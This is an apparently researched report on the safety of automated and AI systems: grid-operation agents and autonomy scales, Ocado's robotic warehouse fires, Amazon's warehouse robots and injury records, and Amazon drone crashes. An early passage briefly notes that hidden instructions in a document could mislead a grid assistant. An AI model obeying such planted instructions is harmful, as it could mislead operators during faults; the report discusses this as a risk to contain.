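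The product had three pilot customers in April 2026. One of them, Munich's municipal utility, was using a local test platform, where the first application for the electricity grid was power flow calculation. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that the first applications were under way in operational grid environments. The announcement does not report how often GridCompanion's answers were wrong, which matters because staff may consult the tool during a fault.

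Read-only access limits the damage from a bad answer or hidden instructions in a document, because the software cannot operate a switch. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the German business publisher Haufe, classifies GridCompanion as an assistant for this reason, although Fraunhofer calls it an agent.

Haufe contrasts GridCompanion with a pilot in the planning department of a local grid operator. The pilot software asks for missing documents itself and copies details from scanned plans into the planning records, which staff then check. It has more authority than GridCompanion because it can change data, but an error in a planning record is easier to correct than a wrong switching action. Haufe advises giving software more authority only where someone can check the result and correct a mistake before it does harm.

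### Germany's six levels

VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, published a scale of autonomy for grid operation in 2020. Its six levels run from manual operation to full automation and describe which decisions software may make and carry out in real time. *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* (2021) explains that the levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars. By 2024 a team was revising the scale and preparing a plan for reaching the higher levels, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024).

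The competition agents would be near the top of such a scale because they choose and carry out every action, and GridCompanion would be near the bottom. A whole utility is harder to place because it might let software adjust transformers on local lines while its operators decide every change to the main transmission lines.

VDE considers a fallback necessary at every level of autonomy in case the computers or communications fail. The fallback can be a safe operating state, a second automatic system or a trained operator who takes over by hand. At high levels of autonomy, the operator is the weakest of these options because operators lack practice.

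A later VDE study, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), recommends that qualified staff keep the final decision even as the use of AI grows. It advises utilities to start with tasks where errors do little harm or where staff can easily check the output. A forecast of tomorrow's demand is easy to check because the utility can compare it with actual demand a day later. A recommended switching action is harder to check because the operator sees only what happened after the chosen action, not what the alternatives would have done.

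### Security standards and safe control

AAIGF-E, a governance framework published in 2026, claims that meeting security standards does not show that an AI system is safe to influence a grid. The claim is logically sound, because security standards cover who can get into a system, who can change its software and whether the owner would notice an intrusion. An agent could meet all of these standards, with no attacker involved and its actions logged accurately, and still respond to the loss of line A by switching off line B, which would leave line C carrying 450 MW against a limit of 120 MW.

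The competitions provide some evidence for the same point. The best agents of 2021 failed in a third of the weeks, although nobody had tampered with their software. The 2026 controller tended to switch off healthy lines, and a security review would not flag this because the software was working as its designers intended.

To measure the gap on a real grid, a utility would need to know how often an agent chooses a harmful action and how often operators overrule it, as well as the rates of missed faults and false warnings that CISA and its partners ask for in their December 2025 guidance. Regulators could request those figures in reviews such as New York's audit of utilities' use of AI. A list of which utilities use AI, and for what, would be a useful start but would not show whether any of the systems were safe.

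In North America, the standards body NERC already sets mandatory reliability rules under the supervision of the federal energy regulator. They require certified operators and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. If a flow exceeds a limit and could cause failures to spread across a region, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back within the limit. Separate NERC standards cover cybersecurity. The utility must meet these rules whatever software it uses, so it cannot pass the responsibility to an agent or its supplier. But an agent can help a utility comply for years without anyone having tested how the agent behaves in a rare emergency.

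The European Union regulates the AI more directly. Its AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, which permits its use but requires, among other things, technical documentation and transparency. Stiasny and colleagues, several of whom work for equipment suppliers or grid operators, warn of overregulation. They say the law's definition of AI is broad enough to cover much ordinary software, and that it is unclear whether every use of AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. An agent that switches transmission lines would be hard to exclude from the high-risk category. The status of an assistant that only reads data is less certain, even though an operator may rely on its answer when there are 15 minutes left.

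## The Ocado warehouse fires

Warehouse robots, unlike a power grid, can usually be stopped safely, with only a few late deliveries as a result. Even so, Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology to other retailers, has had two serious fires in its robotic warehouses. The first, at Andover in Hampshire in February 2019, destroyed the building. The second, at Erith in London in July 2021, damaged less than 1 percent of the storage grid.

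The Andover fire started with an electrical fault, and the Erith fire with a mechanical one, a collision between robots. Neither is known to have resulted from a bad decision by the software, so the lessons are mostly about how people detect and respond to fires.

### A thousand robots under central software

Ocado stored goods at Andover in two grids, one chilled and one at room temperature (the "ambient grid"). A grid is a metal frame packed with stacks of crates. Robots run along rails on top, lift crates out of the stacks and take them to packing stations. Each grid at Andover was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019).

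The authority counted over 500 robots in that report and over 1,000 in a later one, *Presentation* (2019). It may have counted only one grid in the first report and both grids in the second. The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* gives 1,110 robots for the whole warehouse and 600 for the area where crews fought the fire.

The agent is the central software that directs all the robots. IT Pro's *Ocado works out how to control 1,000 robots at once* describes a radio system that contacts each robot ten times a second. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* explains that a robot needs clearance before it moves and reports when it has left a square so that another can enter. This rule should prevent collisions even when a robot breaks down.

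The robots reach 4 metres per second, pass 5 millimetres apart and come within 60 centimetres of the roof beams, according to New Electronics' *Ocado's robot swarm*. A person on the grid would have almost no room to get out of the way, and Ocado did not design the grids for human access.

If a robot can brake as hard as it accelerates, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from top speed in two seconds, over a distance of 4 metres. In the BBC's *Inside Ocado's burning robotic warehouse*, a reporter who had visited Andover before the fire recalls that all the robots occasionally stopped at once.

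### Andover, minute by minute

The fire authority reconstructed the start of the fire from Ocado's security cameras.

| Time on 5 February 2019 | Minutes since ignition | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | 0 | An electric arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | 34 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | 45 | The sprinklers come on |
| After 02:26 | – | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
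| About 02:45 | About 60 | Staff call the fire service |

Ocado investigated the cause with its insurers and the fire service. They concluded that a fault in a charging unit at the edge of the ambient grid set fire to a robot's plastic lid (Euronews, 2019). The charger was a first-generation model that Ocado used only at Andover, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*.

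The warehouse's air-sampling smoke detection system did not detect the fire as designed, and the authority does not explain why. Before accepting a new system, a fire-safety specialist writing for the trade publication IFSEC Global tests it for such weaknesses by staging the kinds of fire that might occur, in the places where detection is hardest. The specialist finds that systems fail these tests surprisingly often.

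Nobody called the fire service when the engineer saw the fire. Ocado's engineers tried to put it out themselves and were still trying when the sprinklers came on. BAFSA, a sprinkler trade body, says staff turned the sprinklers off, hoping to finish putting out the fire themselves. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called 999.

The authority does not give an exact time for the call but puts it about 30 minutes after the engineer saw the fire. That fits the time of 02:44 in the BBC's *Fire sweeps through Ocado's Andover warehouse*. Insurance Journal (2019) gives 02:34, which would leave only eight minutes between the sprinklers coming on and the call.

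Detection took 34 minutes, and the decision to call for help took about 30 more. Firefighters were fighting the fire within minutes of the call. If a working detector had alerted them automatically five minutes after ignition, they would have arrived about 55 minutes sooner, when much less was burning.

### Four days of firefighting

The fire was high in the building and deep inside the stacks. The warehouse had no high-level openings, so crews cut holes in the roof to reach the fire. Neil Odin, Hampshire's chief fire officer, said the building was "not meant for humans to be interacting with the racking", according to Retail Week. FIRE Magazine's *Robot wars* reports that firefighters had visited the warehouse when it was built and raised concerns about their ability to fight a fire there.

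At first Ocado believed the fire was contained in a corner of the ambient grid. It spread that night and brought down part of the roof, Ocado Group told investors the next morning in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). The emergency services set up a 500-metre cordon and evacuated nearly 100 residents because there was an ammonia tank on the roof. Crews tried water jets, compressed-air foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance over four days, but the building was a total loss. Four firefighters needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

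Ocado put the cost of the Andover fire at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The warehouse had handled about 10 percent of Ocado's orders. Insurance covered much of the loss, including £78.6 million that Ocado Group recorded as income in 2021.

It is less clear that leaving the sprinklers on would have saved the building. The fire authority, which had the camera footage, says the fire grew significantly during the five minutes without water. BAFSA goes further, arguing that the sprinklers could have kept the fire small for many hours. Both organisations promote sprinklers, and the authority's July report asked its members to reaffirm its policy of doing so.

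Sprinklers may also work poorly in these grids. Bellamy (2021), in *The warehouse of the future… today*, points out that tightly packed stacks shield a fire from the water and that open-topped containers catch the water. The insurer FM Global had designed the Andover sprinklers and given Ocado an award for them the year before the fire. Turning the sprinklers off was a mistake, but the fire had been burning for 45 minutes by the time they came on.

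### Did the robots keep moving?

The Times reported that firefighters had to dodge robots in the smoke, and that some said the robots kept moving on the grid while crews fought the fire. IFSEC Global traces the claim to an unnamed firefighter. Ocado says a safety system immobilised the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, and it made a legal complaint about the article. The Hampshire fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim.

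The authority's review used security cameras, firefighters' body-worn cameras and radio logs, and neither of its reports mentions moving robots. If robots had seriously obstructed the crews, the reports would probably have mentioned it. But they do not confirm Ocado's account either, so it remains unproven.

Even if Ocado is right, its safety system depended on the alarm, and the smoke detection had failed. The robots may have kept running near the fire for half an hour or more before receiving a signal to stop, though the authority does not say when the alarm sounded.

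### Erith, two years later

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records the call to the Erith fire at 12:42 on 16 July. About 800 staff had left the building before crews arrived, and there were no reports of injuries. The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. The fire damaged only a small part of the grid, but it was deep-seated and took crews more than 13 hours to control, until 02:17 the next morning.

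At first, the brigade called the cause unclear and Ocado mentioned only "material handling equipment on the grid", according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021). Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group said in its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) that three robots had collided. The collision is Ocado's account, since the brigade's notice, last updated the day after the fire broke out, lists the cause as under investigation.

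Digital Trends noted that month that Ocado had not explained why the robots collided. The clearance rule should have kept them apart. A robot might have failed to brake or reported the wrong position, or the central software might have cleared two robots for the same square. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot rule out a software error behind the mechanical fault.

After the Andover fire, Ocado had removed the plastic lids from its robots, saying the lids served no practical purpose. It had also added smoke detectors and planned to put heat sensors in the ambient grid, since only the chilled grid had them. The company credits its fire measures, many of which it introduced after a 2019 safety review, with containing the Erith fire, but it does not say which ones were responsible.

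Removing the lids eliminated the material that had caught fire first at Andover, and the extra detectors could have given earlier warning. The clearest difference was in the response at Erith, where staff evacuated, the sprinklers came on, and there is no report that anyone turned them off. The time of day may also have helped, because a lunchtime fire in a building with 800 people is more likely to be seen early than one at 01:41. Two fires are too few to separate these effects. Erith was partly operating again two days later, and its robots were filling orders the following week.

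Ocado launched a new robot, the 500 Series, the same year. Ocado Group describes it as more cost-effective and made entirely of new components, but neither claim shows whether it is less likely to catch fire.

### Stop the robots or send them home?

When a fire alarm goes off, the software can either stop every robot where it is or recall them all to a parking area. *Top-Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide to planning for fires in automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS), uses both responses in a sample plan for a warehouse with 65 robots. Smoke detectors above the grid recall the robots to their docks. Detectors in the charging area switch off the chargers and stop the robots on the grid, which makes sense because a recall would send every robot towards the fire.

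Halting the robots is faster and more dependable than sending them to the docks. On a grid the size of those at Andover, a robot in the corner farthest from the docks would have to travel 200 metres, which takes 50 seconds at top speed and longer if hundreds of other robots are heading for the same place. The radio link and the central software would have to keep working throughout, and a burning robot could carry the fire across the grid.

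But stopped robots can hinder firefighters, just as stopped cars can on a street. To reach a fire deep in the stacks, crews may have to take the frame apart from the side. The guide tells them to check that no robot is overhead before they remove a column. The robots in its sample plan weigh about 300 pounds (136 kilograms) each, and the sample grid has about one for every 160 square metres. If 600 robots worked on one grid at Andover, there was one for every 16 square metres, so a crew would have had far more robots to check for.

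*Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2025), published by the Nordic insurer If, recommends an area with no storage underneath where all the robots can gather when a fire is detected. It advises against placing chargers above combustible material and recommends that fire alarms go automatically to the fire service or a permanently staffed alarm centre. It also recommends keeping the sprinklers on until a firefighter has reached the seat of the fire, unless the fire officer in charge decides otherwise after careful evaluation.

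Although the smoke detection failed at Andover, an alarm triggered by the sprinklers and sent to the fire service would have summoned crews at 02:26, nearly 20 minutes before staff did. In the 2024 guide's sample plan, water flowing through the sprinklers also sets off the building's fire alarm.

In *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024), Fire and Rescue New South Wales, in Australia, opposes storing flammable goods in this type of grid.

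Neither If nor the 2024 guide says who may stop the robots by hand. An automatic halt is useless if the detectors miss the fire, so the first person to see smoke should be able to stop the whole fleet without asking a manager. The Times gives Andover's output as 30,000 deliveries a week, or about 180 an hour if the warehouse ran around the clock, so a ten-minute stop for a false alarm would delay only about 30 orders.

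Restarting the robots needs stricter control than stopping them, because a robot that suddenly moves could injure a firefighter on the grid. In the Trane cooling trial, either party could switch the software off, but only one could turn it back on. The same rule would suit a warehouse fire, where only the fire officer in charge should be able to restart the robots.

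## Amazon's robotic warehouses and the injury record

People and robots work much closer together at Amazon than at Ocado, which designed its grids so that nobody would normally walk on them. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) puts Amazon's fleet at more than a million robots and its workforce at over 1.5 million people, some of whom work outside the warehouses.

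Strains and sprains from repetitive motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting make up more than half of the recordable injuries at Amazon. The main dispute is whether robots reduce these injuries by doing the lifting or cause more of them by making people work faster. Collisions with robots are a more obvious danger, but engineers know how to prevent them.

### Fences, belts and sensors

The fleet began in 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of wheeled robots. The robots carry whole shelving units to workers standing at stations, who would otherwise walk the aisles. Many of these robots run inside restricted areas, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

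Sometimes a person has to go in among the robots to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam. Fortune (2019) describes a worker who first straps on a light-up belt (Amazon also calls the device a vest). The belt makes the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change their routes. She said she could hear robots moving around her that she couldn't see. The belt is useful because its signal can reach robots before they come into view.

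A newer robot, Proteus, moves heavy carts through areas it shares with people, relying on its own sensors instead of a fence or a belt. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which has a sense of touch, pauses when it bumps into a worker, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Pausing on contact may be acceptable for a gentle arm, but a loaded cart has to stop before it touches anyone.

These safeguards fail in different ways. A fence works even if all the software has crashed, but only while the gate is shut. The belt protects only the person wearing it, and only if every nearby robot receives its signal. Proteus protects anyone its sensors detect in time.

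### How much room a robot needs

A robot that shares the floor must stop before a person walking towards it arrives. The distance it needs is roughly

d = v·t + v²/(2b) + w·(t + v/b) + m

where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, b its braking rate, w the person's walking speed and m a margin for sensor error. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers while it reacts and brakes. The third is the distance the person covers in the same time.

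Suppose a robot reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. A heavy cart halves the robot's braking rate. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers commonly use when positioning safety sensors. The other figures are invented and do not describe Proteus.

| Robot | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed, with margin |
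|---|---|---|---|
| No cart, 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 2.1 m | 3.5 m |
| No cart, 0.75 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 1.9 m |
| Heavy cart, 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m | 3.7 m | 5.8 m |
| Heavy cart, 0.75 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.1 m | 2.9 m |

If someone steps out from behind stacked boxes 2.5 metres away, only the slow robot without a cart has enough room to stop. The robot therefore has to slow down at blind corners before it detects anyone, and its speed limit should depend on its load.

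ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots, including arms. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which include many mobile warehouse robots. The American counterparts are ANSI/A3 R15.06 for industrial robots and R15.08 for industrial mobile robots.

Safety standards have lagged behind changes in warehouse robots. Occupational Health & Safety's *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's* notes that engineers wrote the traditional frameworks for fixed robots in segregated areas, while newer robots recalculate their paths and switch tasks. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) cites an earlier review that called for faster adoption of new standards. Better collision standards would still not limit how many items a person handles in an hour.

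### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The most informative study of Amazon's robots is by Gordon Burtch of Boston University, Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and Kiron Ravindran of IE University. It appeared in the journal *ILR Review* in April 2025. They compared robotic and conventional fulfilment centres, the large warehouses where Amazon stores goods and packs orders. They drew partly on records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019.

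Severe injuries were 40 percent lower at the robotic centres, and non-severe injuries were 77 percent higher, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead only to lighter duties. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale.

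The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those who worked with robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and better than work at older sites, but they reported much higher targets, in some cases two or three times as many items an hour. Some described burnout, and others said they would "zone out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, and nobody verified what they wrote, but the posts offer a plausible explanation for the pattern in the injury data.

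The study compares warehouses as Amazon built and ran them, so the robotic sites may also differ from the others in other ways, such as their age or the goods they handle. The results are several years old and may not apply to the robots Amazon uses now.

### Why the injury figures disagree

Other comparisons of robotic and conventional sites reached quite different results. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that finding based on internal records for more than 150 centres, obtained by the investigative newsroom Reveal. Amazon disputed Reveal's use of the term "serious injury" and said the recovery time it grants inflated the numbers.

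*Primed for Pain* (2021), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, analysed the injury records that Amazon files with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. It compared only "sortable" warehouses, which ship small and medium-sized items. In 2019, the serious injury rate was 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites and 5.1 at conventional ones, a gap of 54 percent.

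Amazon's own figures point the other way. Amazon reported that robotic sites had lower injury rates in 2022, and GeekWire gives the numbers.

| Comparison | Years | Measure | Robotic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Time off work or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | Time off work or light duty | 54% higher |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | Partly 2016–2019 | Severe (time off work) | 40% lower |
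| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | Partly 2016–2019 | Non-severe | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Time off work | 18% lower |

Part of the disagreement is over which injuries count as serious. The coalition and Reveal count a strain that puts someone on light duty as serious, while the academic study counts it as non-severe. A hypothetical conventional warehouse with the same injury rates as Amazon's warehouses overall in 2019 would have, for every 100 full-time workers, 5.1 injuries that lead to time off, 2.7 that lead to light duty and 1.2 others. Applying the study's percentages to these rates gives the rates for a robotic warehouse, which can be used to see how much the definition matters.

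| Measure, per 100 workers | Conventional | Robotic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off work | 5.1 | 3.1 | −40% |
| Time off or light duty | 7.8 | 7.8 | None |
| All recorded injuries | 9.0 | 10.0 | +11% |

The robotic warehouse is much safer by the first measure, no different by the second and slightly more dangerous by the third. But none of these measures produces a gap of 54 percent, so the definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The rest presumably comes from which warehouses and years each group compared, and from any adjustments it made for other differences between the sites.

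Company policy also affects which of the two categories an injury is counted in. Between 2018 and 2020, Amazon's light-duty rate more than doubled while its lost-time rate fell. Around the same time, the company began offering temporary light duty to people who were too badly hurt to do their normal jobs. If robotic sites had more light-duty work to offer, some of the 40 percent drop in severe injuries could reflect injured workers being given light duty instead of time off, rather than less serious injuries.

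Lost-time rates alone can also exaggerate improvement over time, because they leave out injured workers moved to light duty. Amazon says that its global recordable injury rate improved by 43 percent and its lost-time rate by 70 percent between 2019 and 2025. For the United States, the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) shows lost-time cases falling from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The total fell only from 6.6 to 6.0. The Nation (2024) reports an earlier light-duty rate of 5.1 per 100 at Amazon, compared with 1.6 for the rest of the industry.

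Amazon's 15 percent figure for 2022 is the best evidence on the company's side. Assigning injured workers to light duty cannot explain it, because recordable injuries include light-duty cases. Better workstations may have helped. Amazon says its software now stores items so that workers more often reach for them between mid-thigh and mid-chest. But if the conventional group included more warehouses for bulky goods, heavy lifting there could have raised its injury rate. Amazon could settle the question by publishing rates for robotic and conventional sites that handle the same kinds of goods.

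Amazon's comparison with the industry also depends on which warehouses are included. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon used the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, instead of the overall warehouse average of 4.8. Amazon employs 79 percent of the people in that large-warehouse group, so the group's average largely reflects Amazon's own injury record. The coalition has an interest in the dispute because its member unions want to organise workers like Amazon's, but both sides are using injuries that Amazon recorded.

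### Work pace as a hazard

In a conventional warehouse, workers may walk 10 to 20 miles a day. Robots have eliminated most of that walking and some of the heavy lifting, which could explain why severe injuries fell. But walking between shelves gives a picker's arms and back a break between items. When robots bring the shelves to the picker, that break disappears unless management allows time for it.

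Amazon mostly used the time saved by the robots to have workers handle more items. Reveal reported that workers in conventional warehouses had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had to handle as many as 400, according to Carrier Management. Anway, on the labour-law site OnLabor, describes Candace Dixon, who filled shelves at a robotic site and had to place an item every 11 seconds, or about 327 an hour, to meet her quota. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that is about 2,900 items, compared with 900 at the conventional pace. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to her work.

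Software enforces the pace of work. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, a timer starts each time a worker picks or stows an item. If the next one takes too long, the system logs the gap as "time off task" and alerts managers, who can discipline or fire the worker. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres, describes the same kind of measurement through handheld devices. Because the robots usually have the next shelf ready, the system attributes any pause to the worker.

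The best test of this explanation came in 2020. Amazon stopped disciplining people for missing productivity targets that March because of the pandemic, then brought back a revised version of the targets in October. Its warehouse injury rate fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020, and the gap between robotic and conventional sites narrowed to 14 percent for injuries overall. The pandemic changed much else in the warehouses, so the drop does not prove that pace was the cause. But relaxing the targets should not have made much difference if robots caused these injuries only through collisions or badly designed stations.

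Injuries also rise with order volume. In 2024, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day, about a third more than the 770 recorded the week before. The busiest week of the holiday season had 1,043. These figures are counts, not rates, and more people work longer hours in those weeks, so the risk per hour rose by less than the number of injuries did. The academic study is more useful here because it found that robotic sites did especially badly compared with other sites in busy periods.

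Amazon apparently reached a similar conclusion. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary of a Senate investigation, Amazon commissioned internal studies of the 2020 decrease. The study team recommended easing the pressure to work fast, but Amazon's leaders mostly rejected the recommendations to avoid slowing production.

### An injury that builds up over weeks

A collision sensor, which has to react within a fraction of a second, cannot prevent a strain that develops over two months. The robot can keep its distance and pass every safety check while repeated reaches for a shelf, each harmless by itself, injure the worker. The first sign is usually pain, and the injury is then logged if the worker reports it and the case meets OSHA's definition.

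Outsiders learn about injuries much later. The coalition published its analysis of the 2024 records in May 2025, about 16 months after the injuries from January 2024. The logs may also be incomplete. The Senate committee found that Amazon often failed to refer injured workers to outside doctors, which could keep a case out of the official count. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) reported that the committee also accused the company of manipulating its injury data.

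Amazon could detect the problem much sooner, because it already records each scan and, according to the Senate investigation, tracks injuries that it does not report to OSHA. It could check every week whether early complaints of pain rise with the scan rate at particular stations, then lower the rate there before workers need time off.

Slowing the pace of work has a continuing cost, unlike an emergency stop. If Dixon's target had been 250 items an hour instead of 327, Amazon would have needed about 31 percent more working hours to shelve the same goods. Managers therefore have a reason to wait for strong evidence before lowering a target, but injury logs provide evidence only after people are hurt.

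### Fleet routing and Eluna

Newer software affects the pace of work indirectly. DeepFleet, a set of AI models that routes Amazon's mobile robots, reduces their travel time by 10 percent, according to the company statement in PC Gamer's *Amazon will soon deploy more bots than it employs people*. A poor routing decision would mostly cause congestion. When better routing brings the next shelf sooner, managers decide whether the worker gets a longer pause or a higher target.

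Project Eluna is an AI assistant that advises warehouse managers. Amazon announced in October 2025 that it would test Eluna at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the holiday season, starting with package sorting. Eluna uses past and live data from the building to predict bottlenecks and recommend responses. Managers can ask, for example, where to move people, and can follow or reject the advice. According to AI News, Eluna can also suggest job rotations to reduce strain, so it could help with the pace problem if managers asked it to.

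*Real-world grounding in agentic AI* (University of Washington, 2026), by a researcher who has worked with Amazon's fulfilment technology team, describes how such an assistant might suggest a robot path that ignores the load's weight and momentum, which could endanger people. Its proposed remedies include separate programs that check each answer and an agent that halts or asks for a person when it is too uncertain.

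These remedies are well suited to physically impossible advice but would help less with feasible advice that wears workers out. Suppose Eluna recommends moving 10 of 50 packers to sorting. If the packing line must maintain the same output, each of the remaining 40 must pack 25 percent more. Every number in the recommendation could be correct, and the manager would see the bottleneck clear within the hour, but any extra strain injuries would appear weeks later.

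The manager can overrule Eluna, but the packers, who would bear the strain, have less control. Amazon says any employee may slow down or stop work if something doesn't feel right. But in the coalition's 2021 online survey of 996 Amazon workers, 52 percent said that since the start of the pandemic the company had disciplined, fired or threatened workers who failed to keep up. The coalition ran the survey itself and the respondents may not be representative, but the right to slow down gives workers little protection if they expect a warning for using it.

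### What regulators have done about pace

Regulators have known about ergonomic risks in Amazon's robotic warehouses since at least 2015, when OSHA sent the company a hazard alert letter about one in New Jersey.

According to the union coalition's testimony, published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, a later citation at Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, Washington, was the first to treat the pace of work as a violation in itself, separate from equipment height or package weight. DuPont had about 20 serious injuries per 100 workers a year from 2017 to 2019, and 23.9 in 2020. The increase counts somewhat against the theory that easing targets reduced injuries in 2020, although a single site can easily differ from the average. Employers can contest a citation, so it is weaker than a rule that sets a safe pace in advance.

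New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act requires companies to tell workers their productivity quotas, and a later state law requires programmes to reduce ergonomic injuries. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that on 3 November 2026 the state's labour department told unions and other groups it had opened an investigation of JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. Workers' complaints prompted the investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

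One worker at JFK8 complained that supervisors asked for 150 units an hour, while internal messages among managers called 250 the "new normal". The worker said nobody had put either figure in writing. Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. Investigators may therefore have to decide whether a target that managers adjust and software measures counts as a quota. If it does not, a company could comply with the disclosure rule without telling workers how fast it expects them to work.

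## Amazon's delivery drone crashes

When something goes wrong, a delivery drone has to stay in the air until it finds somewhere to land, whereas an Amazon warehouse robot can stop where it is. Between December 2024 and November 2026, at least eight of Amazon's drones fell or hit something. None is known to have seriously injured anyone, but in two cases a second drone repeated the first one's accident within minutes.

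### What the drone decides alone

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms). It takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises on its wings, according to *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 mph (117 km/h) and serves customers within about 7.5 miles (12 kilometres). It drops the package from about 4 metres and climbs away, so it normally lands only at its base.

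The drone takes off, flies and lands by itself. If it meets bad weather, an obstacle or another aircraft, or if several of its systems fail, it begins what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. It switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. A recovery team then collects it.

Amazon describes operator error as "a helpfully limited area in this highly automated system", but operators also have limited ability to help. If one person checked ten drones in turn for five seconds each, every drone would go unobserved for 45 seconds at a time, long enough to fly almost a mile at top speed. A drone also can't stop and wait for an answer as easily as a self-driving car that calls for remote assistance.

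A supervisor can do more before a flight than during it, by keeping drones on the ground when the weather, route or software looks unsafe. It is unclear whether anyone could have done that in time in either of Amazon's double accidents.

### Two falls in Oregon

Two MK30 drones crashed on 16 December 2024 during test flights at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later the other drone did the same from 183 feet (56 metres).

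Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h. No supervisor could have diagnosed the fault and restarted the motors in that time.

The NTSB, the transport accident investigator, confirmed most of the reported chain of causes. According to its probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a recent software update produced an improper altitude indication, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. DroneDJ (2025) traces the false altitude to the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with reflected light. Based on the lidar readings, the software registered the drones as being on the ground and shut down the motors, as it would after a normal landing.

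The software fault is well established, but rain is only a plausible trigger. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. But FLYING says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, and the probable cause does not mention any. A brief local shower could explain the difference. For a later crash at the same range, the NTSB used a weather observation made 20 minutes after the accident at a station one nautical mile away, and an observation like that could easily miss a shower.

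The second drone is harder to assess because the published accounts do not show whether it was already flying when the first one fell. A supervisor could have kept it on the ground if it had not taken off, but recalling it in flight would have started the same landing sequence that had just destroyed the first drone.

### The missing landing switches

The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs under its body that push in when the drone touches the ground. Such switches are common in aircraft landing gear. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. By that account, the switches would have stopped the software from accepting the lidar's false landing signal in Oregon, and the motors would have kept running.

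The evidence for the voting rule is anonymous, but Amazon's reply supports the claim that it removed the switches. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. She called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors and met the FAA's requirements.

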